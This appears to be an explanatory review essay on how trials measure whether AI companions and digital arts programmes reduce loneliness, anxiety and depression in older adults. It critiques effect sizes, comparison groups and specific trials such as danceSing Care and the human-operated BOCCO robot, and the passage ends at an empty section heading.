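# Measuring whether AI companions help lonely older adults: what the endpoints of technology-assisted arts trials can and cannot show

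## Loneliness in later life, AI companions and how trials measure change

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. It is common in old age, though not unique to it, and researchers have tried to relieve it with two kinds of technology. Some have brought music, visual art, storytelling or dance to older people through tablets, video calls and similar devices. Others have given them AI companions, which are apps, voice assistants or robots that hold open-ended conversations partly or wholly to provide company. Trials of both often give participants the same questionnaires before and after, and count a better score as success. Whether a better score shows success depends on what the questionnaire measures and what else happened to the participants in the meantime.

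### Loneliness, isolation and depression

WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) distinguishes loneliness, a painful gap between the connections people want and those they have, from social isolation, an objective lack of connections. Researchers can measure isolation by counting, for instance by asking how many relatives someone saw last month, but they can only learn about loneliness by asking people how they feel. Depression, which is distinct from both, is a mood disorder whose symptoms include loss of interest, poor sleep and changes in appetite.

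Loneliness, isolation and depression can each occur without the others, as three invented neighbours illustrate. A retired teacher lives with her husband, sees her grandchildren on Sundays and enjoys her garden, but has had nobody to confide in since her closest friend died. She is lonely but neither isolated nor depressed. A man upstairs goes most weeks without a visitor or a call, likes it that way, and eats and sleeps well. He is isolated but not lonely or depressed. Another woman sees her daughters every day and wants no more company, but for months she has taken pleasure in nothing and woken at four in the morning. She is depressed but not lonely or isolated. An AI companion might conceivably help the teacher, but the man has no loneliness for it to reduce, and the second woman needs a doctor.

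It is not rare for older people to be isolated without being lonely, or lonely without being isolated. In *Examining the Interrelationships Between Social Isolation and Loneliness and Their Correlates*, Mansfield, Di Gessa and colleagues (2023) used data from a national study of ageing in England. Among participants aged 80 or over, before the pandemic, 38.4% were only isolated, 6.2% were only lonely, 15.7% were both and 39.7% were neither. The isolation figures depend heavily on how isolation was measured. People counted as isolated if they scored at least three points on a six-point index. They got one point for being outside both work and education, as 99.2% of this age group were, and another for neither volunteering nor belonging to a club, as 85.8% did not. Anyone with those two points who also lived alone therefore counted as isolated. *Social Isolation and Loneliness among Near-Centenarians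 and Centenarians*, a study of 94 people aged 95 to 107, found a more even split, with 20.2% only lonely and 21.3% only isolated.

Loneliness overlaps with depression, but most lonely people are not depressed. Abdalla, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness, depression, and generalized anxiety across eight countries*, surveyed 7,997 adults of all ages and found that 17.3% of lonely people passed their threshold for depression, against 4.1% of everyone else. They used a broad test of loneliness, which counted anyone who had felt alone at any time in the past year. The overlap seems to be mainly in low mood. von Känel, Weilenmann and Spiller (2021), in *Loneliness Is Associated with Depressive Affect, But Not with Most Other Symptoms*, found that loneliness went with low mood and hardly at all with most other depressive symptoms, although half of their respondents were 31 or younger. In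 a trial, anything that lifts mood could therefore also lower a loneliness score.

### Mild cognitive impairment and dementia

Many older participants in these trials have some loss of memory or thinking. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is measurable cognitive decline that leaves everyday independence largely intact. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *Mild Cognitive Impairment (MCI)*, 12% to 18% of people aged 60 or older have it, and 10% to 15% of those go on to develop dementia each year. Others remain stable or return to normal cognition, so some participants with MCI will do better on a memory test whatever intervention they receive. WHO's *Dementia* (2026) describes dementia as a condition that gets worse over time and affects memory, thinking and the ability to perform daily activities. In 2021, 57 million people had it. Early signs include forgetting recent events, losing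 the thread of a conversation and struggling for words.

It is uncertain how many of these people are lonely. *Predictors and Correlates of Loneliness and Social Isolation in People With Dementia* reports on 1,547 people with mild-to-moderate dementia, of whom 35.4% were lonely at the start and 39.3% two years later. For MCI, *Prevalence of loneliness and social isolation among individuals with mild cognitive impairment* gives a pooled estimate of 38.6%, with a confidence interval of 3.7% to 73.5%. Leaving out a single study lowers the estimate to 22.7%.

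Part of the difficulty is that people have to understand a question about themselves, recall something relevant, weigh it up and fit the result to one of the answers on offer. Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease*, asked 23 people with dementia to think aloud while they filled in four questionnaires on quality of life. Failures of comprehension, often over abstract words such as "dignity", accounted for 51.2% of the errors, while memory accounted for 4.9%. Error rates ran from about 5% to 18% depending on the questionnaire, so most answers were sound. None of the four was a loneliness scale, but questions about loneliness are fairly abstract too.

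The format of the answer options also matters. Gridley, Baxter and Birks (2024), in *How do quantitative studies involving people with dementia report experiences*, cite earlier work in which people with greater impairment had more trouble with scales running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" than with scales running from "not at all" to "a great deal". Scales are harder to use over the telephone, and one interviewer in *Standardised data collection from people with dementia over the telephone* recalled people who "couldn't hold the scales in their head". *Loneliness among very old people with and without dementia* raises the possibility that people with severe impairment experience their present life partly as their earlier one. If so, a widow who believes her husband is at work may sincerely say that she is not lonely.

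These difficulties may not show up as missing data. In one trial that Gridley and colleagues reviewed, 472 of 474 people with mild-to-moderate dementia completed the main quality-of-life questionnaire at the start, but completing a form is weak evidence that the person understood it. Researchers who doubt the answers may use a proxy report, in which a caregiver or staff member rates the person's state, but this has its own problems.

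### What an AI companion does all day

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) divide conversational systems by purpose in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*. Companion-first systems are meant to provide a relationship, assistant-first systems are meant to perform tasks, though people may also chat to them, and therapeutic chatbots deliver a structured treatment. Older people encounter companion-first and assistant-first systems in several physical forms.

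The simplest AI companion is a chatbot on a phone or tablet. 凤凰网's *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Ami Chat, which researchers in Singapore built for older users. It takes the form of a cartoon Singaporean woman with a warm manner. The user touches a large button and speaks, and she replies in short, colloquial sentences. Some services need no screen. ICT&health's *Als niemand belt, doet AI het... en redt levens* describes a South Korean system that phones tens of thousands of older people every day, asks how they are and reminds them to take their medicine.

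A voice assistant is a loudspeaker, sometimes with a screen, that waits for a command. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a man with MCI who lived alone. Researchers gave him an Amazon Echo and asked him to use it for at least half an hour a day to say good morning to it, hear jokes, play games and meditate. He also used it to video-call his niece, who answered from the cab of her combine harvester. The study treated the Echo, which is primarily an assistant, as a companion, but its scores could also reflect contact with people such as his niece.

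Berlinger (2026) calls talking robots such as ElliQ "semi-embodied", meaning that they share a room with the user, sense when somebody is there and start conversations themselves. ElliQ, made by the Israeli firm Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. According to Fortune (2026), it can light up and speak when its owner enters the room, suggest stretches, give medication reminders and help with messages to relatives. It costs from $40 a month after a $250 joining fee, though public bodies, including New York's Office for the Aging, supply it free. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes one owner, a widow with chronic pain and early-onset Alzheimer's disease, who uses hers for audiobooks, pain tracking, chair exercises and virtual tours of the world.

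Whether a companion uses text or audio determines who can use it. Text requires good eyesight, and audio frustrates people with poor hearing. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, cite a test in which speech-recognition software got about 21% of words wrong for older speakers with dementia, compared with roughly 8% for speakers with normal cognition. The error rate for speakers with mild cognitive impairment did not differ significantly from that of the cognitively normal group. A poor result for a voice companion among people with dementia may therefore reflect speech-recognition errors.

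Early conversational systems relied on replies that a programmer had written in advance, and they soon ran out when a user strayed from the expected topics. Systems built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies, can talk about almost anything, take on a persona and respond to context, as Li and colleagues explain. Research has lagged behind. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, searched the literature up to November 2024 and found 17 eligible studies in older people without cognitive impairment, of which one used a language model. Product names hide the change, because a table would list trials of an early version and the current one under the same name. Some people have had an ElliQ since the test programme of 2019, whereas the current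 version, Oitzman and Demaitre (2026) report, combines several language models.

In some experiments a hidden person types or selects the words that a robot speaks, which researchers call a "Wizard of Oz" design. This is a sensible way to try out a robot before its software is ready. But if participants feel less lonely afterwards, the result is weak evidence about autonomous systems, which generate their own replies, because an attentive person was choosing the robot's words. Satake and colleagues included only autonomous systems in their review for older people, and the same restriction makes sense for any claim about AI companions.

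### How a trial turns answers into an effect

Suppose ten lonely people fill in a loneliness questionnaire scored from 0 to 30, where higher means lonelier. Five of them, chosen at random, get an AI companion for eight weeks, while the other five go on a waiting list. Then all ten fill in the questionnaire again. The endpoint, which is the outcome a trial measures to judge whether an intervention worked, is the change in this score.

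| Companion: before | After | Change | Waiting list: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9 | −5 | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| 16 | 15 | −1 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 18 | 15 | −3 | 18 | 16 | −2 |
| 20 | 15 | −5 | 20 | 16 | −4 |
| 22 | 21 | −1 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Mean 18 | 15 | −3 | Mean 18 | 16 | −2 |

The within-group change is the difference between before and after among people who all received the intervention, here a fall of 3 points. Scores in the waiting-list group fell by 2 points without a companion, perhaps because people join trials at a low moment and then drift back towards their usual level (regression to the mean). The between-group effect is the first change minus the second: −3 − (−2) = −1. Only this 1-point difference might be due to the companion, and with five people in each group, chance alone could easily produce it.

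Questionnaires have different ranges, so researchers convert results into a standardised effect size, which is a difference divided by a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). The same data from these ten people can give very different effect sizes, depending on which difference and which standard deviation researchers use. In each group, the starting scores have a standard deviation of 3.16 and the changes have one of 2. Dividing the companion group's change by the standard deviation of the changes gives 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, which looks very large. Dividing the between-group effect by the standard deviation of the starting scores gives 1 ÷ 3.16, or about 0.32, which most readers would call small.

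Satake and colleagues used the first kind of calculation because too few of their studies had a usable comparison group. To work out the spread of the changes from published averages and standard deviations, they needed the correlation between people's scores before and after. No study reported it, so they assumed 0.5. They repeated the analysis with 0.3 and 0.7, and their pooled figures barely changed. In the invented companion group, the correlation is 0.89, and anyone who assumed 0.5 would get 0.79 instead of 1.5.

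Reliability is the share of variation in scores that is not measurement error. The starting scores in the table have a variance of 10 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). If repeat answers from the same people within a week showed that 2 of those 10 units were error, reliability would be a respectable 0.8. But a change score contains the error of two measurements, so error alone would give the changes a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The changes in the table have that same standard deviation, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the companion suited someone whose score fell by 5 points better than someone whose score fell by 1.

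A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is said to measure. The woman who went from 20 to 15 might have started an antidepressant and begun answering every question more cheerfully, even though her relationships had not changed. Or she might have begun to count the companion as somebody to talk to, which some wordings of a loneliness scale would allow and others would not. Her score would fall by the same 5 points in each case. Even a reliable and valid score does not show whether a 1-point improvement is worth having. That depends on the minimal important difference, the smallest change that people regard as mattering. If that were 2 points on this scale, the companion would have fallen short.

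### An arts session and a companion

Trials of AI companions mostly use the same few questionnaires. In the review by Satake and colleagues, ten of the 12 studies that measured loneliness used a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and ten of the 11 that measured depression used the Geriatric Depression Scale. One study measured anxiety, and none used a validated measure of isolation. Several of the same questionnaires are also used in trials of technology-assisted arts activities, in which a digital device delivers or supports music, visual art, storytelling, dance or similar activities. This overlap can make the two sets of scores seem directly comparable.

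Arts programmes and AI companions differ in ways that loneliness scores don't measure. An arts session has a scheduled time and an end. Someone usually runs it, and other participants are often present, in person or on a screen. Life Story Club, a programme that Omidi and colleagues mention, holds structured conversations about people's lives by phone or video. If its members become less lonely, the cause may be the storytelling, the regular contact with people who listen, or both. Most arts programmes combine an activity with this kind of company. An AI companion has no timetable and may start a conversation itself, and its makers offer the machine as the company.

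AI companions and arts programmes overlap somewhat. ElliQ makes pictures and poems on its screen, and some of the systems in the review by Satake and colleagues sang or danced. Still, a lower loneliness score after a singing group may simply mean that people met others and enjoyed it. The same fall after two months with a companion could mean that the user feels closer to family, feels close to the machine, or has come to want less from other people. If loneliness is defined as the gap between what one has and what one wants, all of these would lower the score. The question is which parts of an arts trial, from its comparison group to its record of harms, can distinguish these explanations when the intervention is itself a social partner.

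## What trials of technology-assisted arts activities measured and found

A common summary of technology-assisted arts activities is that they bring older people small, short-lived improvements in loneliness, anxiety, memory and engagement. Researchers need a comparison group to judge the size of an improvement, because people might have changed anyway. They can only tell whether it lasts by measuring people again some time after the programme ends. Most of the early studies did not set out to measure these four outcomes at all.

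### Early studies mostly tested devices

In *The use of technology for arts-based activities in older adults*, MacRitchie, Floridou and colleagues (2022) searched for research from January 2010 to March 2021 that involved people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. They found 51 papers, of which 28 focused on music and most of the others on visual art, storytelling or film-making. Many of the research teams had built something new. One team made a rocking chair that played music only while somebody rocked it, and another disguised a video screen as a window so that nursing home residents could change the view by adjusting the blinds.

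The median study involved seven people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and only two of the 48 papers that gave a sample size had more than 27. Seven people are enough to test whether someone with dementia can use a device, but far too few to estimate a change in a loneliness score. Most of the teams were testing whether their device was usable. Feasibility was an outcome in 36 papers, which usually reported whether the device or activity had succeeded.

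Sixteen papers reported on the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia, a broad group that includes agitation, depression and anxiety. Thirteen of these measured behaviour, for instance by counting utterances or errors in a task, two used cognitive measures, and one used both. Eight papers reported on quality of life, mostly from questionnaires. Fourteen described people interacting more with their surroundings, for example by communicating or exploring more. These accounts were mostly qualitative and given after the event, which MacRitchie and colleagues warn may have favoured successes. Some papers reported several kinds of outcome. Neither loneliness nor anxiety was common enough to have its own category.

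In 43 of the 51 papers, a facilitator helped people take part. Three activities had no facilitator, and all three involved listening to music. About half of the activities were for one person at a time, but even these could involve a carer or therapist. Much of a good result may therefore be due to the helper, as it may be when a hidden person chooses a robot's words.

### Later reviews cover more studies but few arts trials

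*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* (Bradley, Shanker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 studies of technology that people with dementia use at home or in care homes. Some were much larger than the early arts studies, with up to 415 participants. Only three were randomised trials, and all three tested robotic pets, which are neither arts activities nor conversational companions. Most studies used rating scales of engagement, mood or agitation, but they had few measures in common. Two measured quality of life and two measured wellbeing. The review's summary of outcomes does not include loneliness.

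Ditton, Alodan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the effectiveness and experiences of people living with dementia*, were more positive. They found 73 papers on digital interventions for quality of life, 59 of them with data on effectiveness, and reported benefits for cognition, wellbeing and social relationships. Benefits were more frequent when people used the technology at home and had a set amount of use each day or week. However, the number of studies reporting a benefit does not show how large the benefit was, and the interventions were of many kinds. The reviewers left it to future research to determine how long the benefits last.

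Much of the evidence on memory comes from programmes with no artistic content. Vivas, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The use of digital technology in non-pharmacological cognitive and psychosocial interventions*, collected 114 studies in people with MCI or dementia, up to December 2025. The great majority tested cognitive training, in which people practise tasks that exercise memory, attention or similar abilities. Four included reminiscence therapy, which uses prompts such as old photographs to bring back memories, but the reviewers' list of intervention types has no entry for music, art or dance. Results varied widely, and most of the interventions relied on a trained professional to supervise their use. An improvement in memory after 12 weeks of supervised memory exercises does not show that painting on a tablet would have the same effect.

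The review closest to the subject is Fay and García-Toro's *Digital creative expression programmes for people living with dementia* (2026). From 2,088 records, they found 13 studies of digital programmes in which people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment expressed themselves creatively. Their findings are mainly about how to run such programmes. For example, some participants experienced the online setting as a "safe space", and adjusting a session as it went along worked better than designing everything in advance. The review does not estimate how much participants' loneliness changed.

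Evidence on engagement is thin because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. *Engaging Older Adults With Neurocognitive Disorders in Digital Health Technologies*, a scoping review, found only two eligible studies, and neither used a validated instrument for engagement with digital technology. In one, researchers used memory tests and questionnaires on self-esteem and attitudes to technology as indirect indicators, but someone could do well on all of these and still be bored by the activity.

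The pooled evidence on anxiety is less encouraging than the common summary suggests. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* cites a meta-analysis of 16 trials of technology for people with dementia, which found a large effect on depression, a moderate one on agitation and no benefit for anxiety or apathy. These trials were not limited to the arts. *Comparative efficacy of various art therapies for patients with dementia*, a meta-analysis of therapies that were not specifically digital, included only three randomised trials that measured anxiety, with 179 participants in total, and the therapies did not differ significantly.

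Claims about loneliness are often about what technology might do. For example, *Virtual collaborative creative engagement in a pandemic world* cites an earlier review for the view that technologies "hold potential" to reduce isolation and loneliness in people with dementia, which is a reason to test them in a trial with a loneliness scale.

### The danceSing Care trial

De Nys, Oyebola and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial in four Scottish care homes and also measured anxiety (*Digital music and movement intervention to improve health and wellbeing*). They tested danceSing Care, a commercial programme that a home shows on a large screen in a communal room. It offered three sessions a week, each about 20 minutes long, for 12 weeks. Two combined music with movement, such as chair-based yoga and balance exercises, and the third was music only, often with singing. An activity coordinator from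 the home led the group. Any resident could join in, but the trial included only people aged 65 or over who could consent and understand the questionnaires.

Earlier research on physical activity led the researchers to expect an effect on anxiety of 0.27 standard deviations. They calculated in advance that they needed 110 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, or 132 to allow for dropout. The care home managers advised that this was unrealistic because so many residents had severe cognitive impairment, so the researchers used a rule of thumb for pilot studies to set a target of 36. They recruited 34. On the assumptions of the original calculation, 34 people would give them only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the expected effect, even if the trial went to plan.

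The researchers randomly assigned 17 residents to the programme and 17 to a waiting list, whose members were due to start about 14 weeks later. But the sessions took place in lounges that people on the waiting list also used, and none of the homes kept the groups apart. The attendance registers did not show this because staff recorded only the people assigned to the programme. The researchers found out when they returned for the final measurements. With no true comparison group left, they analysed all the residents together, comparing their results before and after. The table gives the main questionnaire results. Higher scores are worse on every scale.

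| Questionnaire (range) | Before | After | Change (95% confidence interval) | Standardised effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, HADS (0–21) | 6.00 | 4.50 | −1.50 (−2.60 to −0.40) | 0.48 |
| Loneliness, six-item UCLA (6–24) | 12.27 | 10.64 | −1.64 (−2.97 to −0.30) | 0.44 |
| Fear of falling (0–21) | 5.29 | 3.47 | −1.82 (−3.58 to −0.07) | 0.36 |
| Health-related quality of life (6–30) | 15.97 | 14.85 | −1.12 (−2.64 to 0.41) | 0.26 |
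| Perceived stress (0–40) | 12.94 | 11.56 | −1.38 (−3.61 to 0.84) | 0.22 |
| Depression, HADS (0–21) | 6.44 | 6.03 | −0.41 (−1.44 to 0.62) | 0.14 |

HADS is the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which has seven questions on anxiety and seven on depression. Anxiety, loneliness and fear of falling decreased significantly, while the other three changes were small enough that they could be due to chance. The loneliness scale has six questions, with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (often), so a drop of 1.64 points is equivalent to changing one or two answers by one step. The average answer at the start was about 2, which suggests that most residents were not very lonely before the trial.

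The effect sizes of 0.48 and 0.44 are within-group effects, calculated the same way as the 1.5 in the invented trial with ten people. They are larger than most researchers would call small, but they are not comparable with the 0.27 in the sample size calculation, which the researchers had used as a difference between groups. The trial cannot provide a between-group effect, so it cannot show whether the benefit was small, large or absent.

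De Nys and colleagues report a retention rate of 94% (32 of 34 residents), but they had complete data from before and after for only 27 (79%). Of the other seven, three had died, two had withdrawn, one had left the home and one had lost the capacity to consent. The main analysis still covers 34 people (33 for loneliness), so it must include estimated scores for some who were not measured a second time. When the researchers repeated it with only the 27, the effects on anxiety, loneliness and fear of falling were slightly larger, which is some evidence that the estimated scores did not create the result. But the 27 exclude residents whose health had failed, who may well have become more anxious or lonely.

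There is some evidence that the sessions helped. One resident said in an interview that "it brought us all together", and staff described people laughing, chatting and talking about the sessions afterwards. Levels of DHEA, a hormone the researchers used as a marker of healthy ageing, rose significantly, although only 18 people provided saliva for the analysis. Dancing with neighbours three times a week might plausibly reduce fear of falling, anxiety and loneliness.

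Other findings are harder to interpret. If the sessions reduced anxiety and loneliness, one would expect residents of homes that ran more sessions to improve more. They did not, although a comparison of four homes could easily miss such a difference. The researchers tested 16 outcomes and found four significant results, when chance alone would produce about one. Scores on every questionnaire, including one on sleep, moved in the favourable direction, while scores for physical performance and frailty were identical before and after. The programme may have cheered residents up without making them fitter, or residents may have got to know the researchers and wanted to give them good news.

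The trial by De Nys and colleagues may have found no improvement in depression because the depression questions worked less well in this group. Their internal consistency, which reflects how far people's answers to the different questions agree, was 0.66, against 0.85 for anxiety, and a noisier score makes a real change harder to detect. De Nys and colleagues suggest instead that depression was low at the start, but this seems less likely because anxiety started slightly lower on a scale of the same length and did improve. The confidence intervals for the two changes also overlap considerably. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that music and movement relieve anxiety but not depression.

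Even a perfectly run waiting-list control group could not have separated the effect of the activity from the effect of the company that came with it, including a coordinator who sometimes danced with the residents. Testing whether the screen contributed anything would require a comparison group with the same company but no screen.

### Digital and traditional art on a hospital ward

Windle's doctoral thesis, *The Impact of Engagement with the Arts on the Health and Wellbeing* (2019), compared three groups of hospital patients with mild to moderate dementia. Thirty joined an hour of group art with traditional materials, 30 joined an hour of digital art and 30 had no art session. Windle did not assign patients at random. Those in the art groups had chosen to take part, whereas Windle recruited the comparison group on days when no session was running. Patients answered an anxiety questionnaire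 shortly before the hour and again within half an hour of its end.

Average anxiety scores fell from 48.89 to 41.78 with traditional art, from 47.33 to 45.44 with digital art and from 53.11 to 52 with no art. After adjusting for differences such as age and starting anxiety, Windle found that traditional art reduced anxiety significantly more than digital art or no art, and that digital art did no better than no art. *Digital and traditional arts for inpatients with dementia* (Windle, Fancourt and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern. Without a traditional art group, researchers might have attributed the lack of a detectable effect of digital art on anxiety to the patients' dementia or the short session.

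The wellbeing results were quite different. On a six-item questionnaire, patients averaged 24.17 after traditional art, 22.23 after digital art and 15 after no art. Three items, which asked whether patients had felt engaged, enjoyed other people's company and talked to other people, accounted for 6.4 of the 7.2 points between digital art and no art. Patients who had no session had much less opportunity to agree with these items. On feeling safe and secure, the digital group scored slightly lower than the group that had no art. The wellbeing score therefore largely measured whether patients had spent the hour doing something with other people.

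In a trial of an AI companion, two users with identical experiences could score several points apart on this questionnaire if only one of them counted the companion among the "other people".

### Which endpoints have been tested, and for how long

This research provides the best evidence on feasibility. Researchers have shown many times that people with dementia can use a suitable device for music, art or storytelling, usually with help. They have also recorded much about how people behave during sessions, but their measures differ from study to study. The main evidence on loneliness comes from the danceSing Care trial, which lost its comparison group. Anxiety also fell in that trial, but it did not fall after a single session of digital art in hospital, and the meta-analysis of technology trials found no effect on it. Memory has received more attention in research on cognitive training and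 on cognitive stimulation, which uses structured activities and discussion. *Efficacy of digital cognitive stimulation therapy for people with dementia* (2026) reports gains in overall cognition from the digital form of cognitive stimulation, but does not establish how long they last.

Hardly any of the arts studies can show how long a benefit lasted either. Windle took the last measurement within half an hour of the session, and De Nys and colleagues took theirs at the end of the 12 weeks. In *Creative aging in virtual spaces*, 56 older people, 29 of whom had dementia, took part in five group sessions of museum videos and music. Emotional wellbeing rose over eight weeks among those without dementia, but their engagement in meaningful activities did not change. *A review of the factors influencing adoption of digital health applications* describes a study in which 12 people with dementia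 looked at art on a tablet. Their wellbeing generally increased with the number of sessions, but the study had no control group, and a rise during a programme cannot show whether the benefit lasts after it ends.

*Generative artificial intelligence–assisted visual art therapy improves cognition, anxiety, and depression* is an exception. It reports that gains among people with mild cognitive impairment had partly persisted three months after a 12-week programme. Most of the other programmes had no such follow-up, so calling their effects short-lived is a guess. The Scottish residents, for example, may have been as lonely as before by August, or they may have kept friends they made in the lounge.

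## How the choice of comparison group changes the result

Two 2026 reviews of whether conversational systems make older people less lonely appear to contradict each other. In January, Satake and colleagues combined ten studies and found that loneliness fell by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). In May, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials and found no significant effect.

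The reviews addressed different questions. Satake and colleagues compared people before and after they used a system. Gou and colleagues compared people who had been given a system with a comparison group, and included only randomized trials.

### Why both reviews can be right

Gou and colleagues report an effect of −0.67, with a confidence interval of −2.57 to 1.23. The minus sign means that people with a system ended up less lonely than people in the comparison groups, whereas Satake and colleagues counted improvement as positive. Both estimates therefore point towards less loneliness, and Gou and colleagues' "non-significant" estimate is the larger. The units are roughly comparable because, with the correlation of 0.5 that Satake and colleagues assumed, changes in scores vary about as much as the scores.

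The main difference is in precision. With only three trials to combine, Gou and colleagues used a cautious method, the Hartung–Knapp adjustment, which calculates the interval by multiplying the standard error by about 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. Their standard error was about 0.44, so even with the usual multiplier, the interval would run from about −1.5 to 0.2 and still include zero. Gou and colleagues suggest why companions might fail to relieve loneliness, for instance because a machine cannot offer mutual care. But their own interval stretches from an enormous benefit to a large harm, so their data don't show that companions fail.

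The three trials also tested very different things. In Taiwan, a trial of 118 people with mild dementia tested weekly group sessions with PARO, a robotic baby seal that responds to touch but does not talk. In Britain, 33 care home residents took part in a two-week trial of a talking humanoid robot. In the United States, all 50 participants had Amazon's Alexa, but the researchers personalised it more for some groups than for others, so the less personalised Alexa must have served as the control. Averaging these three results would not estimate the effect of having an AI companion.

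The depression results illustrate the effect of a comparison group better, because Gou and colleagues included seven trials that measured depression. Satake and colleagues found a within-group improvement of 0.46 standard deviations. Gou and colleagues found a between-group effect of 0.25. For systems designed mainly for company, the effect was 0.07, with an interval from a benefit of 0.47 to a harm of 0.33. The two reviews covered different studies, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong. But we would expect a smaller between-group effect if some people would have become less depressed anyway.

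Neither loneliness estimate is much evidence about current AI companions, because none of the ten studies in Satake and colleagues' pool or the three trials in the other pool used a language model. Satake and colleagues found one language-model study but could not pool it because it did not report the averages they needed.

### How much lonely people improve anyway

Researchers who want to reduce loneliness often recruit lonely people, which invites regression to the mean. Somebody who has just quarrelled with her daughter is more likely to qualify for a trial that week, and by the time of the second questionnaire they may have made up. A simple formula gives the expected score on the second occasion:

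expected retest score = population mean + r × (baseline score − population mean)

Here r is the correlation between untreated people's scores on the two occasions. Suppose that older people average 40 on the 20-question UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80, and that a trial recruits people who average 50. If r is 0.7, their expected average next time is 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 47, a fall of 3 points without any treatment. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, that is 0.3 standard deviations, most of the 0.35 that Satake and colleagues found.

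The size of the fall depends on r and on the recruits' average score. If r were 0.9, the group would fall by only 1 point, and if the recruits averaged 42 instead of 50, they would fall by less than 1 point even with an r of 0.7. Ten of the 17 studies in the review by Satake and colleagues sought people who lived alone, many of whom are not lonely, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole improvement to regression. But people may volunteer for a companion when they feel especially lonely, even if the study doesn't select for loneliness. Satake and colleagues list regression to the mean among the weaknesses of their estimate.

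A randomised comparison group solves the problem without requiring a value for r. Both groups come from the same pool of recruits, so on average they regress by the same amount, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes it. This is one reason some reviewers accept only randomised trials. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness*, a review of psychological strategies, left out observational studies because they can overestimate effects. But it accepted usual care, waiting lists and rival interventions as comparisons, and these control for different things.

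### A robot with people behind it

The clearest randomised evidence on loneliness comes from a Tokyo trial by Murayama and Takase (2025), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*. They recruited people aged 65 or over who lived alone and scored at least 6 on a three-question loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 12. They randomly assigned 36 people to four weeks with BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, and 37 to a control group that could borrow the robot afterwards. The analysis covers the 68 who finished, 34 in each group. Their average age was 82, and 64 were women.

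| Outcome (range) | Robot: before | After | Change | Waiting: before | After | Change | Difference in change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, UCLA (20–80) | 41.2 | 37.4 | −3.7 | 39.3 | 38.9 | −0.6 | −3.1 (−5.9 to −0.4) |
| Wellbeing, WHO-5 (0–25) | 14.5 | 16.6 | 2.1 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 (0.1 to 3.7) |
| Depression, CES-D (0–24) | 16.6 | 14.6 | −2.0 | 16.6 | 15.9 | −0.7 | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.7) |
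| Contacts with others per month | 36.6 | 36.8 | 0.2 | 37.3 | 37.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 (−7.6 to 7.8) |

Loneliness fell significantly more in the robot group, and wellbeing rose significantly more. Depression, self-rated health, laughter, trust and contact with other people showed no significant difference. Some of the published changes differ slightly from the gap between the published averages, but not by enough to affect the conclusion.

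The people who waited improved by only 0.6 points, much less than in the worked example above. One reason is that their scores were very stable. The published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.93 between the two occasions, which leaves little room for regression. Some regression may also have happened before the trial began, because people qualified on the three-question scale and then took the 20-question one as their baseline. Without a comparison group, researchers would have attributed the full 3.7-point improvement to the robot, and they could not have known that this was nearly right.

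The effect was smaller than the one Murayama and Takase had planned for. An earlier trial of PARO had found a difference of 7 points between groups, so they assumed that a difference of 7 would be meaningful and chose a sample size to detect it. They found a difference of 3.1 points, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 5.9, so the trial is evidence against an effect as large as 7. They suggest that Japanese participants may be more reluctant to express loneliness, or that people living at home respond differently from residents of care homes. The earlier trial may also have overestimated the effect. The 7-point figure was a previous result, not a minimal important difference. A difference of 3.1 points is equivalent to about three of the 20 answers changing by one step.

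The trial is hard to apply to AI companions because people supplied the robot's words, as in a "Wizard of Oz" experiment. When a participant spoke, the robot sent the recording to a trained operator, who wrote a sympathetic answer for the robot to say aloud. Operators worked in shifts, day and night, and participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day. Relatives could also type messages on a smartphone for the robot to speak. Only the scheduled parts, such as quizzes, greetings and reminders to take medicine, were automatic. A woman of 90 said that talking to BOCCO "was similar to interpersonal communication", which was accurate because people were writing the replies.

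Murayama and Takase's trial of the BOCCO robot compared a whole service, including attentive strangers, family messages and daily quizzes, with no service. It resembles a trial of a telephone befriending scheme, with the robot in place of the telephone, and its result would be about as useful as that trial's for predicting what a chatbot can do. Murayama and Takase argue that their findings probably apply to other social robots, because participants said much the same things about BOCCO as people say about fully automated robots. But people can praise two services in similar words and benefit from them by different amounts.

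Politeness may also have affected the answers. Participants knew whether they had the robot, and staff from SECOM, one of the two companies that provided the service, handed out the questionnaires when they came to install and collect the robot. The participants filled in the forms themselves, and the researchers asked them to be honest, but a waiting-list comparison cannot remove this bias because people still waiting have no reason to be polite about the robot.

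### A later analysis that does not fit

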